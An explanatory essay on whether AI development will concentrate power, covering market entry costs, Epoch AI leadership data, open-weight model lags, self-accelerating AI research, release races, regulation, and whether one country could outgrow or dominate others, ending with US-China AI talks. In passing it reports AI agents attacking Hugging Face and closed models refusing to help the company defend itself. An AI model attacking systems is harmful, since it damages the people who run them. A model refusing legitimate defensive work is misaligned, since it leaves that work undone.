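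Data gives leading developers only limited protection from rivals. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which then attracts more users. But Korinek and Vipra say that such data isn't the main source of improvement, and if each extra conversation improves a model less than the one before, a smaller rival can catch up. Newcomers do have less text to train on, since 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software by 2024. Developers increasingly fill the gap with text that other models generate, but this takes computing power, so the need for chips replaces part of the data barrier.

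Researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. But a leading developer's own researchers can leave and become challengers, much as an autocrat's most dangerous rivals tend to come from his own government. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines in 2025. A large company can respond by hiring the challengers. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

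Customers may also find it hard to leave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, points out that an AI assistant that has learned someone's habits is difficult to replace, because a new one has to learn them from scratch. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69% of the market for generative AI at the end of 2023. Less than a year later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI still had far more users than any of them.

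### How many developers can the market hold?

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained how entry costs limit the number of firms. In a simple version of his model, customers spend a total of *S*, and each firm pays a cost *F* to enter, which it can't recover. With *N* equal firms, competition reduces total profit to *S*/*N*, and each firm gets an equal share of that, or *S*/*N*². Firms keep entering until the next one would lose money, so

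*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

If the market is worth $100 billion and entry costs $4 billion, the market holds five firms, each earning just enough to cover that cost. A sixth would reduce each firm's earnings to about $2.8 billion, so it stays out. If entry costs $25 billion, the market holds only two firms.

Korinek and Vipra write that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too, and they don't know which will grow faster. If the entry cost triples every year while the market only doubles, the number of firms falls by about 18% a year, and a market that began with five can support only one after five years.

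So far *F* has been fixed, but firms can raise it themselves. If customers prefer the best model and extra spending reliably improves a model, each developer has a reason to outspend the others, and more so in a bigger market. Suppose the market grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If *F* stays at $4 billion, the market could support 15 firms. If competition pushes spending up to $40 billion per firm, it still supports only five. Sutton's main finding was that growth need not bring more competitors into industries of this kind.

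This only works while customers will pay for the improvement. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), the research firm RedMonk argues that the test for a model is whether it is good enough for practical work, and that several cheaper models passed it between April and July 2026. A company that uses AI to sort invoices can settle for one of these, but an army or a security agency has a reason to keep paying for the best model because its opponents use AI too.

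### Seventeen new leaders from three companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than fifty tests into a single capability score for each model. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days. Some of the changes in the lead were too small to be statistically significant, so clear leads lasted somewhat longer.

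These are changes of model, and often the new leader came from the same company as the old one. A later table from Epoch AI, with scores up to August 2026, names the developer of each model. Joining up consecutive leaders from the same company gives these spells:

| Company in the lead | From | Days in the lead | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | 1 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | 1 |
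| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | 2 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 | 2 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | 4 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 | 4 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Still leading when the table ends | 1 |

Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, a new OpenAI model overtook another OpenAI model. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, but needed twelve new models to do so, which suggests that its rivals were close behind. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, shows a later top score of 174 and twelve changes between companies since GPT-4.

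No company outside these three has led since GPT-4 came out, although several newcomers have come close. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it was one of the three highest-rated developers in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. On Epoch's scale, xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of the leader in July 2025, but xAI found it harder to keep up than to catch up, and a year later Grok 4.5 was almost nine points behind. Thinking Machines' first models scored about 150 in July 2026, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier.

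A newcomer has taken the lead before, if a company about three years old counts as one. Anthropic was that age when its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. Since then, training has become far more expensive, and the three leaders have had time to build up revenue, data centres and customers.

The economist Brad DeLong reads the scores more optimistically. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, he argues that if the top model's lead over the rest has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the winner no longer takes the whole market. But percentages mean little on this scale, because Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to one model and 150 to another, and could have chosen other numbers. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A small technical lead can also come with a large share of customers, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

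### The models that anyone can download

The strongest check on the leading companies may come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

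The four-month figure is generous to open models, because Epoch counts one as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and that companies sometimes hold back their strongest models.

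Later figures are mixed. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that on tests of hacking and computer security, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December. The methods differ, so these numbers don't establish a trend, but none suggests that the leaders' advantage is growing.

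@IT reports that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open-weight, rose from 4.5% of companies' usage on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 to 63% in early July 2026. But OpenRouter is a service for switching between models, so its customers are probably among the least attached to any one supplier. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the competition for customers now went beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", and described a fear that cheap open models would destroy the leading companies' profits.

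A free model is also of limited use without computers to run it, so open-weight models spread knowledge of how to do things much more evenly than the capacity to do them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, is too large for ordinary machines. If an incumbent and a challenger have the same model but the incumbent has a hundred times as many chips, the incumbent can run a hundred times as many copies and use them for weapons, research or surveillance.

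The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models for years, but has not published those of its newer Muse Spark. Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, and RedMonk finds that developers are taking longer to publish parameters after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. A developer that gives its model away still has to pay for training the next one. Some can fund this from advertising, cloud computing or chip sales, and the Chinese government supports several others. If these sponsors lost interest, the lag could grow quickly.

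### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Korinek and Vipra identify an advantage that leading companies in earlier digital markets lacked. A company with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster, and then use that model to develop the one after. They call this the intelligence feedback loop and think it could eventually produce a monopoly, as long as progress doesn't become too much harder.

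A developer that uses its AI to build better AI will pull further ahead only if this adds to its lead faster than rivals can catch up by imitation. Suppose a leader's better tools add 3% to its lead each month, while its rival closes 5% of the gap by hiring its staff, studying its products and buying access to its models. The lead then shrinks by 2% a month and halves in about three years. If the tools add 8% instead, the lead grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years. A fairly small change in how useful AI is for research could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

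Companies have started to publish figures relevant to the first of these numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing the code that serves models to users. People remained central to the research. The median researcher at OpenAI said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. If that is accurate, a rival with no such agents would need about two thirds more people to keep up.

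Serious rivals can use AI agents too, because companies sell access to theirs and publish open models that are only months behind. But access is expensive. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October. A newcomer with a hundred researchers would pay about $60 million over a working year for the same use per researcher, while OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models.

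If a company keeps its best model to itself, the loop also runs faster than customers can observe. Its researchers have a tool that no rival can buy, so the company's lead grows faster and imitation gets harder.

### The rush to be first

If being first brings a lasting advantage, companies have a reason to release AI before they know it's safe. Choi and colleagues model two developers that can each release a model now or test it first. Suppose there is a 70% chance that both models are safe and a 30% chance that neither is, and the market will be worth 100 in profits if they are safe. Releasing before testing costs a company 5 on average, because the damages it can expect to pay exceed its early sales.

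If both companies test before release and then split the market, each can expect 35. If one releases early and secures 80% of the market, it can expect 51 and its rival 14. The rival would do better to release early too, so both take a risk that neither wanted, and each ends up with 30. If being first secured only 55% of the market, releasing early would bring 33.5 instead of 35, and both would test first.

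A developer without rivals can also wait, so ending competition could make AI safer, though it might also make it less safe. In the same paper, a monopolist releases at the best time for society only when its share of the possible harm matches its share of the possible benefit. If it would bear a fifth of the harm and keep half of the benefit, it still releases too soon.

Releasing second can have advantages. When tests are unreliable and two companies' models are similar, one company can let the other release first and see whether anything goes wrong. Choi and colleagues find that both may then wait longer than would be best for their joint profits. The short leads in Epoch's data suggest that releasing the best model brings little lasting technical advantage, although it may still win customers who then stay.

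### Withheld models, mergers and cut-off access

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI set these limits for safety reasons, but withholding a strong model also prevents outsiders from training their own models on its answers, a common method of imitation called distillation, and gives the chosen organisations a head start on their competitors. The few companies that OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 in 2023 included Duolingo and Morgan Stanley.

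Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools, to stop the feedback loop from creating a monopoly. Such access conflicts with keeping dangerous tools away from people who might misuse them. Restrictions can also send customers to challengers. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Closed models refused to help the company defend itself, so it used Z.ai's open GLM model.

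Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to a September 2026 report by The Next Web. Nvidia also develops models, so it could give its own more prominence on the site or make other models harder to run on rival chips. But it earns most of its money from chips, and it sells more of them when many companies train and run AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter that summer against restrictions on open models. A company that dominates one part of an industry often wants competition in the next part. The purchase may therefore help challengers to OpenAI and Anthropic while making Nvidia harder to displace.

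Access can also end after a merger. Cursor, a popular program for writing code, let its users choose among models from several developers. After SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. If OpenAI earned $10 from each Cursor user and $30 from each one who switched to its own coding product, cutting Cursor off would earn it more money only if more than a third switched. Fewer would switch if Cursor could offer a good open model instead, so the threat of a cutoff would be much weaker.

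### When rules keep challengers out

Complying with safety rules costs money, and incumbents can usually afford it more easily. Where entry already costs billions, the rules have little effect on it. If they add $100 million to an entry cost of $4 billion, the number of firms in Sutton's formula falls by about 1%. But for a start-up that could otherwise enter for $50 million, the same rules would triple the cost.

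Lawmakers can avoid this with size thresholds that spare small entrants, as in Illinois's SB 315. California's 2025 law, SB 53, reserves its strictest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under a law like this, even a well-funded newcomer with an enormous model avoids the strictest duties until it has high revenue.

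Rules about who may supply AI could matter much more. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted that it might ban American firms from using their models. By the end of that week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had backed the letter that Huang published. At the time, Kimi K3 scored about 157 on Epoch's scale, and Inkling, the larger of Thinking Machines' new American open models, scored about 149. The best models have been gaining around 14 points a year, so a ban would have set back American users of open models by roughly seven months. By December the setback would have been shorter, because Amazon's Ergo was only 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's figures.

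Choi and colleagues still see a case for rules that stop companies from releasing AI too early, since competition alone can push them to do so. Such rules need not protect incumbents if every developer has to pass the same tests. But a licence that officials can refuse without giving reasons can protect them, because an incumbent that controls the government can use it to decide who may compete.

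### Does cheap AI help newcomers in other industries?

AI can be expensive to develop but cheap to use. A small company can now rent a model that writes software, drafts contracts and answers customers, so it doesn't need to hire people for all of that work. How much this lowers the barriers to entry in an industry depends on what newcomers have to pay for.

Suppose that it costs $10 million to enter either the accounting software industry or the medical device industry, and that AI cuts the cost of programming by three quarters. If programming makes up $8 million of the cost of entering accounting software, entry now costs $4 million and the market can hold about 58% more firms. If it makes up only $1 million for medical devices, entry still costs $9.25 million and the number of firms rises by about 4%. AI does little to reduce the cost of factories, clinical trials, professional licences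 or earning customers' trust.

Established firms also have records that newcomers lack. Korinek and Vipra give the example of a manufacturer that adapts a model to its own history of production plans, machine faults and deliveries. Newcomers may have access to the same model, but not to those records. Where customers choose on quality, incumbents can also use cheaper software to add features instead of cutting prices, which raises the standard a newcomer has to meet.

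Even where many new firms enter, they may all depend on the same few suppliers. A thousand new software companies that rent their AI from two developers compete with one another, but either developer could charge them more or cut them off, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor. If the government controlled those two developers, it could do the same to a newspaper or an opposition party. Open-weight models reduce this risk for anyone who can also get enough chips.

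## Could one country or bloc pull ahead for good?

Today there are nearly two hundred states, several of them with nuclear weapons, so an incumbent would be free of foreign rivals only if something removed them. One state could conquer the others, or its economy could grow so large that theirs no longer mattered. Either would leave a single dominant state. Rivalry could also end while several powers survived, if they bound themselves by a treaty that none could break or if attacking became hopeless for all of them. Those powers could still watch and copy one another.

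### A lead that feeds itself

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large.

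AGI could change this, because a country could then turn its output into more workers by building computers and robots. The new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers, and the growth rate would itself rise as the economy grew. Davidson represents this with an equation in which growth depends on the square of an economy's size, *Y*:

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*²

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. Each economy's size at time *t* is then *Y*₀/(1 − 0.1*Y*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting size.

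| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 4.95 | 200 | 2 | 101 to 1 | 99% |

Davidson argues that if the leader's and follower's economies grow according to the same law, and the follower's never shrinks, the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. This would require output to double every couple of years or faster at some point. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

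Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because countries that trade freely grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might get there by leading in AI. Britain's weight in the world economy rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

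Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. For example, only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its former level. A leader whose economy then doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months and still have the larger economy.

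### When growth runs out of room

At time 5 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it must fail before then. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and there may be a limit to how good technology can get.

Suppose these limits cap each economy in the example at 20. The leader reaches the cap at time 4.5, when it is eleven times the size of the follower, and stops growing. The follower keeps growing and reaches 20 five years later, at time 9.5, so the two economies end up equal. If the caps differed, the final ratio would depend on how many resources each side had, not on who got AGI first.

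Davidson accepts that a technological lead would disappear in this way unless the leader used it to take resources nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep a nine-to-one lead even after everyone else had equally good technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but nobody could easily enforce it against such a country.

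It's less clear that space would help a smaller leader. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if the others saw what was at stake and hurried to claim their share. Davidson leaves open whether arriving first would be enough to take nearly everything.

### RAND's model of leader and follower

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models the same question in more detail. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in the quality of their AGI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions add a gap in other capital.

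Let *x* be the leader's advantage in quality and *z* its advantage in use, both measured in logarithms. Once any initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the yearly changes in the two gaps are

*x*′ = *ax* + *βz*

*z*′ = *ρx* + *bz*

The number *a* is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader's AI improves itself, and *b* is negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too. A leader that uses AI more widely learns more about how to improve it, and *β* measures how much more. Better AI is also worth using in more places, and *ρ* measures this effect.

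The follower catches up if *a* + *b* is below zero and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so that either gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other gap didn't exist. Then *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, *βρ* is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though the follower is copying as fast as before. If *a* is positive, because the leader's AI improves itself faster than the follower can copy it, the follower can't catch up.

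A hardware shortage slows the leader's expansion, but it doesn't necessarily keep the follower from falling behind. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and power stations, the shortage becomes a barrier to entry that only the leader can afford to overcome. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence between them but doesn't prevent it.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and a head start of three months to two years. The follower was on course to catch up in about 21% of runs. In another 28% the gap was widening, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer after twenty years. In the remaining 51% the leader became at least a hundred times richer.

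These percentages depend on the range from which Sytsma drew *a*, so they are not forecasts. The range was −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight started from the assumption that the leader's AI improves itself faster than others can copy it. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5%, ended with such a gap. So economic feedback can produce extreme dominance without self-improving AI, but it rarely does in this model.

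The length of the head start had surprisingly little effect on whether the follower caught up, which happened in 20% to 24% of runs at every length. A longer head start mainly widened the gap in runs where the follower did not catch up.

Sytsma also took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and asked what would have happened if the follower had acted once the leader was five times richer. The follower's possible actions were "denial", which means restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand, and "containment", which means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

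| Follower's response | Hundredfold gap avoided if AI improves itself | Hundredfold gap avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The figures for denial may make the follower look stronger than it is. A country five times poorer than its rival is unlikely to control the supply chains its rival depends on. The best-known attempt at denial so far is also by the leader, the United States, against China.

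The model also keeps its rates fixed however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. The model leaves out alliances and war, and he doesn't claim that a decisive economic advantage would be permanent or would let the leader give orders to everyone else.

### Can followers copy fast enough?

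Davidson thinks the most serious objection to his own argument is that rivals could copy the leader. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. He says this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model they can buy access to, and they can take a robot apart to copy it.

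The leader's own companies would spread its technology further. AI that can do any amount of thinking is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

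Davidson therefore concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that a democracy would willingly make itself and its allies poorer to do this, but a small group that had seized power and ran the economy through obedient AI might. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

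Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from doing this to one another.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in an online discussion with Davidson that Davidson was giving copying too much weight. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal while foreign engineers still worked at human speed, a product would be obsolete long before they worked out how to make it. Spying would also become harder, because the secrets would be in data centres and no human would know them. At that speed, he argued, a six-month lead would equal about fifty years of ordinary military progress.

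Davidson replied that the followers would also have AI, which should speed up copying as much as inventing, and that a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too weak to keep up during such rapid progress. Davidson granted that this was plausible, but expected the burst of software progress to run out. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of industrial growth still ahead.

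Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast factories and robots can multiply before the followers' AI catches up. Suppose the leader has six months and everyone else's industry doesn't grow. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's useful machinery has to triple it to match the rest, which requires a doubling time of just under four months. A country that starts with 5% has to multiply it by 19, which requires a doubling time of about six weeks. Davidson finds it hard to say whether doubling times of under three months are realistic so soon. Kokotajlo thinks it at least possible that superhuman AI would find much faster methods, perhaps using microscopic machines.

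Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about companies that own something the leader needs. Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and sell to the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy the company, lure away its staff and suppliers, or steal its data. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because such companies keep their most valuable secrets offline or in people's heads.

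The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The estimate covers only that skill, not chips or factories. A lag of this size is fairly modest at the present pace. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed the same, it would equal three to six years of progress at today's pace. If copying also became ten times faster, the lag would shrink to a few weeks, and the followers would be no further behind in capability than they are now.

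### A rich country still can't give orders to a nuclear power

A country can outgrow a rival and still be unable to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and they don't need a large economy to do that.

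To disarm such a country, an attacker has to destroy or intercept practically every weapon. Suppose the country has 100 missiles and the attacker can stop each with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is still 63%. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need to stop each with 99.99% probability. It would also have to trust that figure without having tested it in a real war.

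Davidson conceded that he should have discussed this, but replied that a country with nearly all of the world's output would also have far better technology and would probably find a way to disarm its rivals eventually. Winter-Levy has written about how AI might weaken deterrence, for instance by finding hidden missiles. A rival would have good reason to add weapons or hide them better while it still could, and a slow rise to dominance would give it more time to do so than a sudden one.

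Other states might stop one country from pulling ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain sole control of overwhelmingly powerful AI, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing its data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter every state from trying. But governments would need to notice the attempt in time, and they might not believe a threat to attack a nuclear power's data centres. The leading country could also use sabotage to stay ahead. Kokotajlo expects the first country with superhuman AI to use its lead of a few months to slow its rivals down.

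Superior technology has a mixed record even against opponents without nuclear weapons. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's large but older tank forces in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that armies which disperse, hide and coordinate well can survive against far better weapons, and that Iraq's army did these things badly. The United States had an enormous technological advantage over the Taliban for twenty years, but the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 as American forces withdrew.

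The Taliban won partly by outlasting a country that had grown tired of losing lives and money. This strategy would probably work less well against a conqueror that lost robots instead of people. Conquest would then be the most thorough way to end foreign rivalry, since it removes the rivals' governments as well as their advantage. The conqueror would also have to rule the populations most likely to resent it, and how long its rule lasted would depend on how it handled them once nobody outside could help them.

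### Peace among several powers

Rivalry between countries could lose most of its strength even if no country dominated the others. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that when defending is much easier than attacking, a state can make itself safe without threatening its neighbours, so arms races and wars become less likely.

Suppose an attacker needs *r* times the defender's resources to win. The larger of two states can then conquer the smaller only if it holds more than *r*/(1 + *r*) of their combined resources. That threshold is 50% if *r* is 1, 75% if *r* is 3, and about 99% if *r* is 100. Defence dominance therefore protects a moderately weaker state very well, but might not protect the follower at the bottom of the growth table, which is outmatched by 101 to 1. An order of this kind would be safest if defence became dominant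 before anyone pulled far ahead, or after growth had stopped.

A division of territory could also end with an invention. The land walls of Constantinople, built in the fifth century, held off attackers for about a thousand years until Ottoman cannon broke through them in 1453. At technological maturity, no such inventions would be left to make, so a division of territory could last indefinitely. Each state would be safe from conquest whether its government was good or terrible. People in badly governed states could still be influenced by the example of better ones, unless their rulers managed to block it.

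A treaty could produce a similar peace even where attack was easy. The usual obstacle is that a state can't guarantee it will keep its promises later, a problem the political scientist James Fearon analysed in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Suppose two powers are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. They are equally strong today, so each can expect 40 from a war. In ten years the rising power will have an 80% chance of winning, and could then expect 64. It would then reject any peaceful division that gave it less, leaving the declining power with at most 36, so the declining power does better by fighting now for an expected 40.

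Suppose a rising power and its rival would both prefer to agree to a permanent split of 55 to 45. In ten years the rising power would want to break the agreement, and with today's means nobody could stop it. The agreement would hold if both sides first handed control of their weapons to AI systems built to uphold it. The same arrangement could divide the resources of space, or stop part of a bloc from pulling ahead of the rest.

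The difficulty is verifying that each side complies, as it would be for any partners who shared an AI. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. For AI, inspectors would need to look inside each country's most closely guarded computers, and each country would worry about what the inspectors might learn.

A treaty enforced in this way could last as long as its machines stayed loyal, and how far it entrenched the existing order would depend on its terms. If it only prevented conquest, governments could still rise and fall within each country. If it also obliged the signatories to protect one another's governments, anyone challenging one government would face all the others too. The signatories could include an amendment procedure, but only those they had given a vote could use it.

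### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are far from a treaty of this kind. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after their governments last held one. They set it up in September. According to the two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by or in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

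These commitments to talk don't limit what either country may build or how it may use it, and they include no inspections or penalties. A channel for incidents could still be valuable, because a government that knows an attack came from a malfunctioning AI is less likely to retaliate. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent lists further aims for the dialogue, including sharing good methods for testing advanced models.

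Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

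Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a foreign inspector who saw an officer approve an attack couldn't easily tell whether the officer had made the decision or merely accepted a machine's recommendation. The agreement also wouldn't stop either country from building a far stronger army than the other's, as long as a person gave the orders.

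Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for leadership in AI. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States still licenses sales of Nvidia's less advanced H200, though Bessent says China is ordering few of them because it wants to develop its own. These controls fall well short of the effort Davidson thinks a leader would need to make, but they are meant to keep a rival behind. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.
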